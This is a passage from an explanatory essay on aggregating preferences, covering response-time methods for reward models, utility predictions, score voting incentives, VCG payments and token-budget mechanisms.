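| Electorate | Share choosing "long and formal" over "short and informal" | Share choosing "long and informal" over "short and formal" | Share making the same choice about length both times |
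|---|---|---|---|
| Split over length | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Split over formality | 50% | 50% | 0% |

If each person makes only one plain comparison, the electorates look identical. Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per person identify the entire mix of weights in the population. One comparison is also enough if people say whether their preference exceeds a set strength, and this works for almost every choice of that strength. Halpern and colleagues note that a planner who knows the whole mix can pursue other aims, such as maximising Nash welfare. The comparison between people still comes from giving every arrow the same length.

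Asking people to choose the best of three options also reveals more than asking them to compare pairs. Suppose x, y and z each win half their comparisons with the others. If people's tastes for the three are unrelated, each might be the favourite of a third of the population. If x and y are nearly identical, they might split half the first choices, leaving z with the other half. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) proves that pairwise choices cannot identify these correlations between tastes, while best-of-three choices can under the conditions of its model.

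### How quickly people answer

People often decide faster when they have a strong preference. In the drift-diffusion model from psychology, a person gathers noisy evidence about two options until it reaches a threshold for one of them. The evidence drifts towards the better option at a speed equal to the difference in utility. The choices alone, without the response times, follow the Bradley–Terry model.

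We can apply this to the three populations whose pooled choices were all tied. A threshold of 2.5 gives the sharpness of 5 used before. The average times below are in the model's own units.

| Population | Share choosing a | Average time when choosing a | Average time when choosing b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% strongly prefer a, 80% slightly prefer b | 50% | 4.7 | 6.1 |
| 20% strongly prefer b, 80% slightly prefer a | 50% | 6.1 | 4.7 |
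| Everyone is indifferent | 50% | 6.25 | 6.25 |

The response times distinguish all three. In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) derive a weight for each response time. They then average the weights, counting choices of a as positive and choices of b as negative. With the right weights, this gives the average difference in utility whatever the mix of preferences, even if each anonymous person makes only one choice. The planner does not need to know the threshold in advance and can infer it from the pattern of very fast responses.

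This method did as well as one that was given the threshold, in tests on simulated choices and on real choices between a smaller payment sooner and a larger one later. A method that used only the choices stayed biased even with more data.

The common unit comes from assuming that everyone has the same threshold and equally noisy evidence. Doubling one person's utility differences, threshold and noise together leaves their choices and speed unchanged. A careful person may also take longer than an impulsive one when the same amount is at stake. Echenique and colleagues discuss adjustments for different thresholds and for the time people spend reading.

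In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) sort each annotator's choices separately, from fastest to slowest, so they don't compare one annotator's speed with another's. They then train a reward model to give larger differences in reward to the faster choices. If an annotator takes 1.2 seconds over one choice and 2.3 over another, the model learns that the first preference is stronger, but not by how much.

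On simulated data, ResponseRank matched ordinary Bradley–Terry training with 61 to 83 per cent as many comparisons. The response times were simulated too, and the tests on language models used agreement between annotators instead of response times. The method can recover strength of preference more efficiently, but it fits one utility function for everyone, so it doesn't show how to weigh a slow annotator's strong preference against a fast annotator's weak one.

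### Predictions of people's utilities

A planner may have predictions of voters' utilities from a machine-learning model or from survey answers that could be wrong. Filos-Ratsikas, Kalantzis and Voudouris (2025), in *Utilitarian Distortion with Predictions*, ask how much a deterministic rule can gain from correct predictions while limiting the damage from incorrect ones. They assume that each voter's utilities add up to 1.

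Merely predicting the best option does not help. Suppose there are ten options, every voter ranks option o second, and the voters' first choices are split equally among the other nine. Suppose also that o is predicted to be the best. Selecting o risks an unlimited loss because nobody ranks it first. To avoid this risk, the rule must select one of the other nine, but it may then lose a factor of order m², where m is the number of options, if the prediction is correct.

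Predicting how much each voter values their favourite is more useful. With m options, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues achieve a loss of order λm if the predictions are correct and m³/λ if they are not, where the planner chooses λ between 1 and m. They prove that no deterministic rule has a better trade-off, even with predictions of every utility. With ten options, ignoring constant factors, setting λ to 1 gives a loss of 10 if the predictions are correct and 1,000 if they are not, while setting it to 10 gives a loss of 100 in both cases.

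A much simpler method is a lottery, in which the planner tosses a coin to choose between the option with the greatest predicted total utility and the winner under a good ranking-based rule. The expected total is at least half the greatest possible if the predictions are correct, and at least half what the ranking-based rule would achieve alone if they are wrong.

### Scores and the temptation to exaggerate

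In score voting, every voter rates each option, usually on a fixed scale, and the option with the highest total wins. In the high-C profile, honest voters using a scale from 0 to 10 would give 10 to their favourite, 9 to C and 0 to their last choice. C would win, and it also has the greatest total utility. But one of the A-first voters can change the winner by giving C a 0.

| Scores | Total for A | Total for B | Total for C |
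|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 20 | 10 | **27** |
| One A-first voter lowers C from 9 to 0 | **20** | 10 | 18 |

The voter gains 0.1 units of utility when A wins instead of C, but total utility falls from 2.7 to 2. The B-first voter could respond by raising their score for C to 10, but C would still have only 19 points. If all three voters gave 10 to their favourite and 0 to everything else, the scores would contain no more information than a plurality vote.

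*On the Welfare of Cardinal Voting Mechanisms* (Bhaskar and Ghosh, 2018) shows that requiring a truthful rule, under which nobody gains by lying, loses most of the benefit of numerical reports. With n voters and m options, even the best truthful deterministic rule can choose an option whose total utility is lower than the maximum by a factor of order mn. Letting one voter decide can lose just as much, because that voter may value every option at 1/m and pick one, while nearly everyone else values the same other option at 1.

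Even when people report scores, any truthful lottery can fall short of the greatest total utility by a factor of order √m. Some truthful lotteries that use only rankings already achieve a factor of order √(m log m), so scores can improve on them very little. For truthful rules that always select a unanimous favourite, the shortfall can be a factor of order m.

We can do better if we accept small incentives to lie. Bhaskar and Ghosh describe a rule that limits the gain from lying to a small amount chosen in advance and achieves nearly the greatest total utility. They also find that when voters keep adjusting their scores in response to one another, some stable outcomes are arbitrarily bad, but those that arise from natural patterns of adjustment are close to the optimum.

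Even honest scores would not be comparable between people. Two people can both give an option 8 when one expects great enjoyment from it and the other merely finds it better than most. In both the low-C and high-stakes profiles, the third voter would honestly give B 10, C 1 and A 0 on a scale that runs from their worst option to their best. Scores add the strength of preference that rankings leave out, but the planner has to assume that ten points cover the same amount of utility for everyone. Bhaskar and Ghosh state this assumption and normalise each voter's utilities to add up to 1.

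Descriptions can make a scale more uniform, for example by defining 0 as severe pain and 10 as perfect comfort. The planner must then assume that each description corresponds to the same level of utility for everyone. This assumption resembles List's suggestion of fixing a connection between utility and something observable.

### Paying with money or tokens

Money has the same unit for everyone, and having to pay discourages exaggeration. Suppose the B-first voter would pay £1,000 to get B instead of A, and the two A-first voters would each pay £200 to get A instead. The total offered is £1,000 for B and £400 for A, so B wins. Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, each voter pays for the loss their vote imposes on the others, so the B-first voter pays £400.

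That voter does best by reporting honestly what B is worth to them. If it were worth only £300, they could still win by claiming £1,000, but they would have to pay £400. Understating B's value could only lose them a benefit worth more than its price.

But the amounts people offer also depend on their wealth. If the A-first voters are poor and an extra pound is worth five times as much to them as to the B-first voter, their combined loss from B is worth 2 × 200 × 5 = 2,000 of the B-first voter's pounds, and A has the greater total utility. The planner could multiply poorer people's offers by a larger number, but choosing that number requires the comparison between people that using money was supposed to avoid. Robbins's objection to the argument for redistribution applies here too.

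This problem is less serious when only one person's preferences matter. Whitfill and Slocum's labellers stated how much they would pay for a better chatbot answer, and those amounts could be used to compare one labeller's gains on different prompts. Adding up the amounts from several labellers would again give the rich more weight.

Giving everyone an equal budget of tokens removes the advantage of wealth. In *Optimization-friendly generic mechanisms without money* (Braverman, 2021), a computer repeatedly looks for an outcome that maximises a weighted sum of people's utilities. In each round, people choose how much weight to place on their own preferences and spend tokens according to the effect this has on everyone else. If the process settles, everybody either gets what they most want or uses up their budget, and people gain little by misreporting their utilities. Braverman does not prove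 that the process always settles, and leaves most of the work on voting to a separate project.

A budget that covers many decisions also lets people save tokens for what matters most to them. When the three tenants choose hallway paint, the one with the allergy could spend heavily on that vote while the other two save their tokens for their own priorities. But equal budgets give everyone the same overall influence, as normalising over all of a person's decisions would, so a tenant whose illness raises the stakes of every decision would have no more tokens than anyone else.
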